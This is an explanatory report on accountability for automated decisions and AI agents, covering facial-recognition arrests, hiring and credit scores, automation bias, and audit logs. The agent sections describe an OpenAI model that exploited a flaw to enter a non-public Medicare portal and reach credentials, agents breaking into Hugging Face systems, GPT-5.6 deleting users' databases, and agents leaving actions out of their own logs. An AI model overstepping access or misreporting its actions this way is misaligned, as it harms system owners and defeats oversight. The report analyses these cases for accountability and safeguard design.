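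The pilot has reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. They found that from January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). These reductions would include treatment that doctors never requested because they expected a refusal or a delay. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

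### Facial recognition leads that became arrests

Police forces that use facial recognition usually classify a match as an investigative lead, which officers must corroborate before they arrest anyone. The software learns from data, and its output passes through several people before an arrest.

Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police searched for his face using a still from the shop's security video, and the search returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Their report carried a warning that it was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause for arrest. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

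The contractor's choice added very little to the software's match, although it looked like independent human confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a person who compares the same video with the same photo will tend to see the resemblance too. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, and its police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or hold a line-up based on a match without other evidence.

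In 2022 a detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, sought a warrant to arrest Randal Reid, who lived in Georgia, for the theft of designer handbags. Reid's name had come from facial recognition, according to his lawsuit, but the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention the technology. The judge signed the warrant, and Reid spent six days in jail. The judge had full power to refuse the warrant and no reason to fear doing so, but could not question a match that the affidavit did not disclose.

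### When a vendor scores and an operator acts

When the software belongs to another company, each side can say the other made the decision. A loan applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in its 2023 ruling, which depended on whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every instance when the applicant had a poor score. The judges worried that if the agency didn't count as making the decision, it would owe the applicant no explanation of it, while the lender, which did count, couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling closes that gap in protection for scores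 that nearly always determine the outcome, but it is still debatable how it applies to a lender that gives a score real but limited weight.

Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants, makes much the same defence as SCHUFA did. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software, and every one of them rejected him. He says one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday answers that its software evaluates qualifications and the employer chooses.

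On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed Mobley's class action against Workday to continue (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). Workday must answer claims under California civil-rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, including the claim that its tools used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. The judge had earlier accepted that a vendor can share liability if an employer hands part of its hiring to the vendor's tools. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday discriminated against anyone.

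Montgomery regards Workday's defence as a way of avoiding accountability. A reviewer sees the recommendation without the reasoning behind it, and the record shows only that a human approved it, not whether she could realistically have done anything else. Montgomery calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she does not control.

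This is a fair description of PxDx as the former employees described it. It is less certain for Workday's customers, because some recruiters may well read the applications that the software ranks low. Whether the employer decides, as Workday claims, depends partly on what each employer's recruiters do. An employer gains little by claiming that the vendor decided, since Montgomery notes that the employer is responsible for a discriminatory result whether it built the screening tool or bought it.

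### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer can have the time, the file and the power to disagree, and still follow the software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop looking for information oneself. Researchers first described it in cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found the effect "fairly robust" across fields, though almost none of the early work dealt with government decisions.

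The main exception they discuss is a set of three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a number predicting the teacher's performance. The researchers told some that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. In none of the experiments did participants follow the algorithm more often than the person. The civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after a scandal over the tax authority's use of an algorithm, followed the algorithm less often than the person.

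This is good evidence that officials don't always defer to algorithms more than to people, but weaker evidence that human review works, because the experiments compared two sources of advice. An official who defers equally to an algorithm and a colleague shows no automation bias by this measure, but she is still not making up her own mind. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to accept a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, so their prejudice affected which outputs they checked.

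Newer experiments use AI that participants are more likely to trust. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by roughly 23 percentage points. That is a serious drop, but much smaller than it would have been if the doctors had always followed the wrong advice. The trial was small and involved no real patients.

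Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased version, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. Participants were not filling a real job, and a recruiter who must work with the new hire might take more care.

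Kazim and Tomlinson report that people rely on software more when several tasks compete for their attention or when its output is hard to verify, and that work demanding too little attention may have the same effect. An officer with 600 near-identical suspensions to approve could face both problems.

### Measuring whether the reviewer decides

Courts have usually inferred from the circumstances that human review was nominal, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023 for some of Uber's driver deactivations. An operator can measure whether its own review is nominal before a case reaches court.

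Review time per case is the easiest measure to obtain, because the software often logs it already. A time of 1.2 seconds is close to proof that the reviewer did not read the medical file, because nobody can read one that fast. Ten minutes proves little, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Approving cases in batches also distorts the average. An auditor can set a sensible minimum by timing a few independent reviewers on the same kind of file, and then count the decisions that took less time.

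The override rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. If software proposes 1,000 refusals and the reviewer overturns 20 of them, the override rate is 2%. A low rate alone does not show whether the software is accurate or the reviewer is rubber-stamping, although operators often cite it as a sign of the first and critics as a sign of the second.

| Situation | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals the reviewer catches | Wrong refusals sent out |
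|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Accurate software, reviewer who overturns 20 at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 |

In the arithmetic behind the table, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overturns by mistake. The override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so the rate alone cannot determine *e*, *c* and *f*. A high override rate does not prove care either, because a reviewer may overturn the wrong cases. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges replaced the software's recommendation with harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

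The override rate becomes useful once someone else has measured the error rate. If an independent team checks a random sample of outputs and finds 20% wrong, a 2% override rate means the reviewer is catching at most one wrong output in ten. A low override rate can also matter legally, whatever its cause. A lender that almost never departs from a score may be careful and right, but it will struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score.

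An operator can test a reviewer directly by seeding the reviewer's queue with cases whose recommendations are known to be wrong and counting how many she catches, much as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors. Ten cases are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, because one who catches half of all errors would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. Measuring a decent reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many more cases. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly lie between about 27% and 73%.

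The operator must make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real person, and should not tell the reviewer which week the test will run. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Ms Adler lost her housing allowance because the payroll data contained another woman's job. An officer who sees only that payroll record could catch every planted arithmetic mistake and still approve the suspension, because the record supports it. To test for that kind of error, the operator has to plant a false record and see whether the officer checks it against another source, for instance by telephoning the employer.

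## AI agents that act outside their permission

In the cases so far, software produced an output, such as a score or a face match, and an organisation acted on it. An AI agent is software that chooses actions and carries them out itself. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, and it may search websites, run programs, send emails or move money, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It may send money that can't be recovered before anyone reviews what it did.

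After an incident, people tend to ask whether the agent "was allowed" to do what it did, which confuses access, permission and responsibility. Access is what the agent's credentials (its passwords, keys and logins) let it do. Permission is what someone with the authority to decide has said it may do. Responsibility is who must answer for the result. A hotel cleaner's key opens every room on her floor, but the hotel permits her to enter only to clean, and if she reads a guest's letters, the hotel must answer to the guest. Hotels accept this gap between access and permission because a cleaner knows she could lose her job for misusing her key, a deterrent that doesn't apply to an AI agent.

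### A refund agent with a £100 limit

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The manager has instructed it in writing to keep each refund under £100. The agent pays refunds with the shop's ordinary credentials, which allow up to £5,000 per refund because staff occasionally have to refund expensive items such as sofas. Nobody has set a limit on the daily total.

| What the agent does | Within the instruction? | Does the payment system accept it? |
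|---|---|---|
| Refunds £80 | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds £400 | No | Yes |
| Refunds one customer £80 five times | Yes, as written | Yes |
| Makes 300 refunds of £90 overnight | Yes, as written | Yes |
| Refunds £6,000 | No | No |

The single £400 refund is the simplest case because the agent had access but lacked permission. The manager can point to her instruction, but for the customer and the bank, the shop paid. The five £80 refunds are harder to judge. The manager presumably wanted a person to look at large sums, but the agent paid out £400 in total without violating her written instruction. Whether it had permission is unclear because she never considered this case. In the overnight run, which cost £27,000, the fault lies in the permission itself.

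If the agent can make 200 refunds a day and always follows the instruction, the shop can lose just under £20,000 in a day. If it ignores the instruction, the payment system will let through up to £1 million. The shop could close that gap by lowering the ceiling on the agent's credentials to match the instruction and adding a daily limit of £2,000. The payment system would then refuse the £400 refund and stop the overnight run after 22 payments. In the week after Christmas, however, honest customers would have to wait for their refunds until somebody raised the daily limit.

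### How the limits get lost

The refund agent's main weakness is that its limit exists only as an instruction. An instruction makes a language model much less likely to take an action, but doesn't make the action impossible. The model may misread the instruction, or give it less weight after processing hours of other text, which may include contrary instructions from a stranger. A ceiling in the payment system would block refunds above the limit however the model interpreted the manager's instruction.

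Many agents inherit the full access of the person who starts them. An employee's login usually gives her access to far more than any one task needs, because tailoring it is tedious and her employer trusts her judgement. When an agent uses her login, the systems it reaches generally can't distinguish its actions from hers.

Operators often rely on approval prompts to keep agents within their permission. The agent stops before a risky step and asks the user to confirm. But a developer who has confirmed sixty harmless steps in an afternoon will probably confirm the next one too, even if it deletes a database. As in other cases of nominal review, a person approves without really checking, but here the reviewer also chose the tool and is in a hurry for it to finish.

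The identity of the person who gave the original instruction can also be lost when one agent calls another. Suppose the refund agent passes a case to an accounts agent that has its own credentials. The payment system then receives a request from the accounts agent, which was not given the £100 limit. Security engineers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide powers uses them for a requester who does not have them.

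### Coding agents that deleted live data

Software developers give agents some of the widest access, because an agent that writes and runs code needs to change files. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model had deleted their files and entire working databases without authorisation. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records these reports and adds that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. This evidence is fairly weak, because the entry comes from the OECD's AI incident monitor, where its summary is AI-generated and not offered as the OECD's official view.

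"Without authorisation" could describe quite different failures. One developer may have told the agent to leave the database alone, and the agent didn't follow the instruction. Another may never have mentioned the database, but started the agent under a login that could delete it. A third may have approved a prompt without reading it properly. A more obedient model wouldn't have helped the second developer, who hadn't given it a limit to follow. Giving the agent a copy of the data, and credentials that couldn't access the original, would have protected all three.

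OpenAI's warning also affects who is responsible for the damage. A developer who reads such a warning and still connects an agent to live data has accepted some of the risk, at least in relation to OpenAI. The developer's customers, whose orders were in the database, accepted no such risk and will hold the developer responsible.

### Who answered for Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within days. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the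 chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why a customer should check one page of the site against another.

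Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, so it was hardly an agent in this section's sense, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The case is still relevant because the airline's internal rules mattered so little. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. He did not need to decide whether Air Canada had permitted the chatbot to promise that a claim could be made late. By the same reasoning, a shop whose agent promises a customer £400 would have a weak defence if it relied on an instruction the customer never saw.

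Joseph Pintarich, a taxpayer in Australia, lost his case after relying on a misleading computer-generated letter, but the judges were not deciding whether anyone had been careless. It is still uncomfortable that he recovered no money when the misled airline passenger did.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It is run by Services Australia, the agency that paid and cancelled benefits under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

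According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI asked an experimental model during internal training and evaluation to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had difficulty getting the figures and then took unauthorised steps that gave it access to non-public material. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

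Nobody had given the OpenAI agent a login for Services Australia's files, but it got in through a weakness in the site's security. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had given it permission to do so. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". If an OpenAI researcher had told the model to get the figures by any means, it would have had the researcher's permission but still not the agency's.

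Responsibility is less clear than it was for the chatbot. The Australian government wants to bring criminal charges if it can, but on 29 September it had not yet determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said a task force would examine whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law still suits a world with such AI, as reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Computer-crime offences usually require a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI did, prosecutors have an intrusion but no one to charge with it, much as the majority in *Pintarich* found that there was a letter but no decision. A civil claim for carelessness, like Moffatt's, requires no such intention, but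 it does require damage, and the agency's losses may be little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the site.

### Eighty-three days to a notification

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. That review followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it.

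The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of it on 19 September. Albanese justifiably called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, but his own government was responsible for nine of the days before his office found out.

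OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. Its first account was still inaccurate. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, Anews reports, the company acknowledged that the model had accessed both credentials and internal files. In the meantime, Services Australia's minister had received a briefing that repeated the first account and rated the incident "low impact". Kwon now accepts that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information.

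Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its models did things nobody intended. It is spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents, though it is easier to tell from a log what an agent did than what anyone had permitted it to do.

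Disclosure has so far depended largely on OpenAI's own choices. Six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for reporting such behaviour. The Australian government is considering a mandatory scheme, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days in August and September, but not the eight weeks before that, when neither side knew there was anything to report.

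### Delegated credentials and agent identity

Engineers' main proposal for closing the gap between access and permission is the delegated credential. The agent receives its own credential, instead of using a person's login, and the credential records who delegated the task, which actions it covers, the maximum amount and when it expires. The system receiving the agent's requests checks each one against those terms. The refund agent's credential might allow it only to issue refunds on the manager's behalf until midnight, each under £100 and totalling no more than £2,000 a day. OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password, already uses limited credentials of this kind.

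Delegated credentials can also identify the original person when one agent calls another. The refund agent would give the accounts agent a credential with no more permissions than its own, still carrying the manager's name and the £100 limit. The payment system would then apply the limit to the accounts agent too, provided it checks that credential rather than the accounts agent's own, broader one.

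A related proposal, agent identity, would give each agent an identifier that leads back to the organisation running it. A website could then refuse unknown agents, or at least contact the organisation responsible. If the agent in the Medicare case had presented an identifier, and Services Australia had checked its records, the agency could have telephoned OpenAI in June.

These measures constrain an agent only where a system checks them. Nobody had issued the Medicare agent a credential for the files it opened, so a narrower credential would not have kept it out. Only better security on the site or tighter limits on the agent's environment could have. Air Canada's chatbot also needed no special credential to give a customer false information.

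A credential also cannot contain much judgement. It can enforce a £100 limit, but "refund customers who deserve it" is at least as hard to program as the housing law's "reasonable grounds to believe", so a £90 refund to a fraudster passes every check. Somebody also has to choose the limits. If they are so tight that work keeps stopping, staff will ask for wider ones, and a busy administrator may well grant £5,000 again.

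A victim can know which organisation ran an agent without knowing whether that organisation, one of its employees or nobody is liable. On 10 September, Services Australia received a message naming OpenAI, but nearly three weeks later the government still could not say who was legally responsible.

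## Logs that cannot reconstruct a decision

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August because it had kept records of what its models did in June. Anyone who disputes an automated decision also depends on stored records, usually written by the organisation they are in dispute with. Even a large log may not explain the decision. The invented housing agency, for example, could store a million lines about its servers and still be unable to explain why Ms Adler lost her allowance.

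### Seven things to store

A reviewer who wants to reconstruct her suspension needs seven things.

| What to store | In Ms Adler's case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | The payroll record the system read that night | Whether the data or the model was at fault |
| Model and rule version | The version that scored her, and the rule on suspension | Whether a rerun tests the system that decided about her |
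| Threshold | 80 | Whether her score should have led to suspension |
| Output | 86 | Whether the agency followed the software |
| Human action | None: no officer opened the file | Whether anyone with the power to suspend her chose to |
| Reasons given at the time | An undeclared full-time job | Whether the agency acted on the reason it now gives |
| Notice sent | The letter itself, with date and address | Whether she had a fair chance to answer |

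Inputs are probably the easiest to lose, because many databases keep only the current version of a record. Suppose the payroll company corrects its mistake in May. In June the agency runs the case again with the corrected record, gets a score of 12 and tells Ms Adler that the system works. Without a copy of the old record, nobody can trace the fault that matched her to another woman's job, or find the other households it affected.

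The log needs an entry for human action even when nobody acted, because a blank field could mean either that no officer looked or that the software doesn't record it when one does.

Reasons have to be recorded when the decision is made. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which proposes ten questions for a decision record to answer, explains that American courts have judged agencies since 1943 on the grounds they gave when they acted. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an agency to elaborate on its original reasons later, but not to provide new ones. A reason written down afterwards may be true, but a reader can't tell it from an excuse. Australia's employment department had this problem when it tried to work out, years later, which of the 964 people would have lost their payments under a lawful decision.

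### Records from before and after the decision

The seven items do not tell a reviewer who chose the threshold of 80, or who left the officer and the fourteen days out of the specification. People made those choices months before the software read Ms Adler's file. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore want operators to keep records across the whole life of a system, so that an outsider can review both a single decision and the process behind it. They call this reviewability, and divide the process into four stages:

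- Commissioning: what problem the operator wanted to solve, how it assessed the legal and other risks, and what it agreed with the vendor.
- Model building: where the data came from, how developers cleaned it, and how they trained and tested the model.
- Decision-making: what went in and came out, what staff did, and what followed for the person.
- Investigation: who audited the system, what they found, what the operator changed, and what it disclosed to whom.

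The missing fourteen days would turn up in the commissioning records. A choice to match people by name and date of birth would probably turn up in the records of how developers prepared the data.

The idea comes from English administrative law, which focuses more on how a decision was made than on whether it was right. A reviewer who works this way rarely needs to understand how a model works internally. She can check which factors the designers selected, which data they fed in, and whether the law allowed the agency to rely on them.

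Cobbe and colleagues argue that operators should record how staff actually use the system, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. In Cigna's case, a court would learn far more from a log of 50 denials submitted in ten seconds than from a written procedure under which a doctor reviews each claim.

The paper cites the case of an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the software belonged to a third party and its workings were protected intellectual property. An operator that buys a system without a contractual right to the vendor's records may be unable to answer such a request even if it wants to.

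Recording everything takes enormous storage, buries the useful entries, and creates detailed files on often vulnerable people, which the police or a thief might want. The paper instead recommends recording what is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need it. This is sensible advice for an honest operator, but it leaves the operator to judge what is relevant. A housing agency that expects complaints about its threshold has a reason to keep no minutes of the meeting that set it. Often, though, minutes are missing only because it didn't occur to anyone that the meeting mattered.

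### What the EU AI Act requires operators to log

From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will set a legal minimum that takes some of that choice away, but it is not very specific. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and to the operator's monitoring in use. These purposes mostly concern how the system behaves in general, so a log could serve them without containing the letter that any one household received.

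The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a search for a face from security video. For these searches, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Such a log would identify the person who checked a match like the one against Robert Williams in Detroit, but it would not show what other evidence that person looked at.

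According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for vendors.

Six months is a short time to keep logs. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, unlawful cancellations went on for well over a year before outside lawyers raised the problem. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would by then have had none for the earliest cases. The phrase about the system's purpose ought to require longer retention where people have more than six months to challenge a decision, but an operator in a hurry will probably keep logs for only six months.

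These duties may also not apply to software like the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and a program that only applies rules written by a person arguably doesn't do this.

### Reasons that the screen has no room for

An operator can log every field its staff fill in and still fail to record part of their reasoning if the software has no field for it. Examiners who make the initial decision on US disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), a series of screens and required fields. The part discussed here uses no machine learning. The screens take the examiner through the five steps of the legal test, and eCAT then produces a Disability Determination Explanation. Judges who later review the claim read that document as the agency's account of its decision.

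Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that eCAT's screens determine what a court can see. If the regulations permit an argument but eCAT makes it impractical to enter, the argument will be missing from the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it, overlooked it or had nowhere to put it.

His example is a change in version 9.0. Without amending the regulation, the SSA configured eCAT so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" base a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, one of the agency's numbered rules for deciding claims. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the SSA was preventing a mistake, which is a good use of software, and Talbert does not identify a claimant who lost because of the change. He concedes that eCAT is the weaker of his two cases. In the stronger one, US immigration authorities removed "release"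 from the recommendations their risk-assessment software could make, and one study estimated that releases fell by half.

Talbert wants agencies to disclose such design features and to consult the public before changes that substantially alter the reasoning available to officials. In the meantime, agencies could more easily help courts by storing, with each decision, the version of the screens used and the options they offered. In the Australian case, that record would have shown that the officer answered a question about the job seeker's excuse but was not asked whether to cancel her payment.

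### A hash chain with three entries

Somebody may change a log entry after it is written. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

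h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record at position i, and h(i) is its fingerprint. For example, the online shop's refund agent pays refunds of £80, £400 and £90, although its limit is £100. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund and keeps the last three digits. The initial fingerprint is 0.

- h(1) = 7 × 0 + 80 = 80
- h(2) = 7 × 80 + 400 = 960
- h(3) = 7 × 960 + 90 = 6,810, which leaves 810

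Somebody later changes the £400 to £40 to hide the breach. An auditor who recalculates the chain detects the change, because the second entry comes to 600 where the log has 960, and the third comes to 290 where the log has 810.

A person who controls the whole log could replace those fingerprints as well, and the new chain would be consistent. The protection therefore depends on a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint in someone else's hands. An auditor who wrote down 810 on Friday will notice on Monday that the third entry now has 290. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a refund of £1,400 would also give 960. Real hash functions produce far longer fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that matches.)

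If the £400 refund never reached the log, the chain holds only £80 and £90, with fingerprints of 80 and 650. Every calculation is correct, and the auditor's checkpoint is also 650 because the refund was never in the chain.

Even this limited protection is rare for AI agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on a scale from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Only two approaches in its survey had any protection against undetected changes.

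### Why a second writer is necessary

A better hash function would not fix the missing refund. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a more general result, using the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. In one version of a month, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another version, it sends the same two and a third that nobody approved, and leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints do not help, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted.

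The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that other record-keepers are accurate. Under those assumptions, a breach is much easier to prove than compliance. One unapproved email proves a breach if the list of approvals is complete and independent. To support the firm's claim that it sent none, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

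That evidence has to come from somewhere the agent does not control, such as the mail gateway that handles every outgoing message. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The auditor still can't say that the agent broke the rule, because a person may have used the account, but she now knows to ask who sent the fourth email. The paper also cites a recent experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

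The bank statement is the natural second record for the refund agent, and it will show the £400. The housing agency could compare its suspension log with its bank's list of payments. Every household in the log should have stopped receiving money, and every household that stopped receiving money should be in the log or have left the scheme. This would not show whether an officer approved anything, which needs another record.

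How separate the second writer must be is debatable. Zhao and colleagues accept a gateway run by another team in the same firm. This protects reasonably well against a faulty agent, but much less well against managers who want to hide something. OpenAI's search for further incidents has the same limit. It can find more breaches in the company's own records, but it can't establish that there were no others unless outside records, such as the affected websites' server logs, agree.

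### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, opens a file to summarise it for an employee, the customer's audit log should show which file it opened. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for a security company, noticed that the log sometimes didn't. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told him on a call that it did not plan to inform customers. Korman adds that another researcher had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

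Korman thinks the log is probably wrong at any organisation that used Copilot before the fix. He found the gap by accident, so ordinary users may well have triggered it too, but he had no figures on how often this happened. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the repaired version and found the file names in place. It also describes the flaw more narrowly, as an entry that lacked the name of the file. An investigator who finds an entry without a file name still knows that an employee used Copilot at that moment and can ask her about it, but he would have no reason to ask if the whole entry were missing.

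The repair doesn't restore the missing names. A hospital that needs to know who read a patient's file in June 2025 may get an incomplete answer and not realise it, because Microsoft chose not to tell customers. Anthropic similarly warns administrators of its AI products that if staff get access before someone turns recording on, nobody can fill the gap later.

A customer can test a log by performing known actions and looking for the entries. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) did this with Microsoft's tool for building agents. In September 2025, four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft listed as logged produced no entry. All four were logged after a fix in October, but logging for two of them then became unreliable again, so one successful test is evidently not enough. In March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce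 the problem.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The most damaging British example involves accounting software with no AI. Fujitsu supplied the Horizon system to the Post Office, whose local branches are mostly run by subpostmasters, small businesspeople working under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. In *When Computer Says No*, Clapton (2024) puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900 over 16 years from 1999. Courts convicted people based on a computer record, and a record from a machine-learning system would raise the same difficulty.

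A Horizon shortfall proved only that two totals differed. The cause could be theft, a typing mistake or a bug, and an investigator needed the detailed transaction data that Fujitsu held to tell which. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in many cases not obtained the transaction data, and had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

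A hash chain would have done little for the subpostmasters. If a bug writes a false shortfall into the accounts, the chain preserves the false figure. They needed records from outside Horizon, such as bank deposits and customers' receipts, and they needed Fujitsu's list of known errors.

Until 2000, English law required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves a lot of time when nobody seriously doubts the computer. But a subpostmaster who wanted to rebut it needed evidence of faults, which her prosecutor and its supplier held.

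Parliament quashed hundreds more of the convictions by statute in May 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records in criminal cases. One possible reform would let a prosecutor rely on the presumption only after handing over the software's error reports and change history. Routine cases would stay fairly cheap, since most operators already have that material. An operator that doesn't have it would have to prove that its software worked.

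## Audits that miss or do not correct the fault

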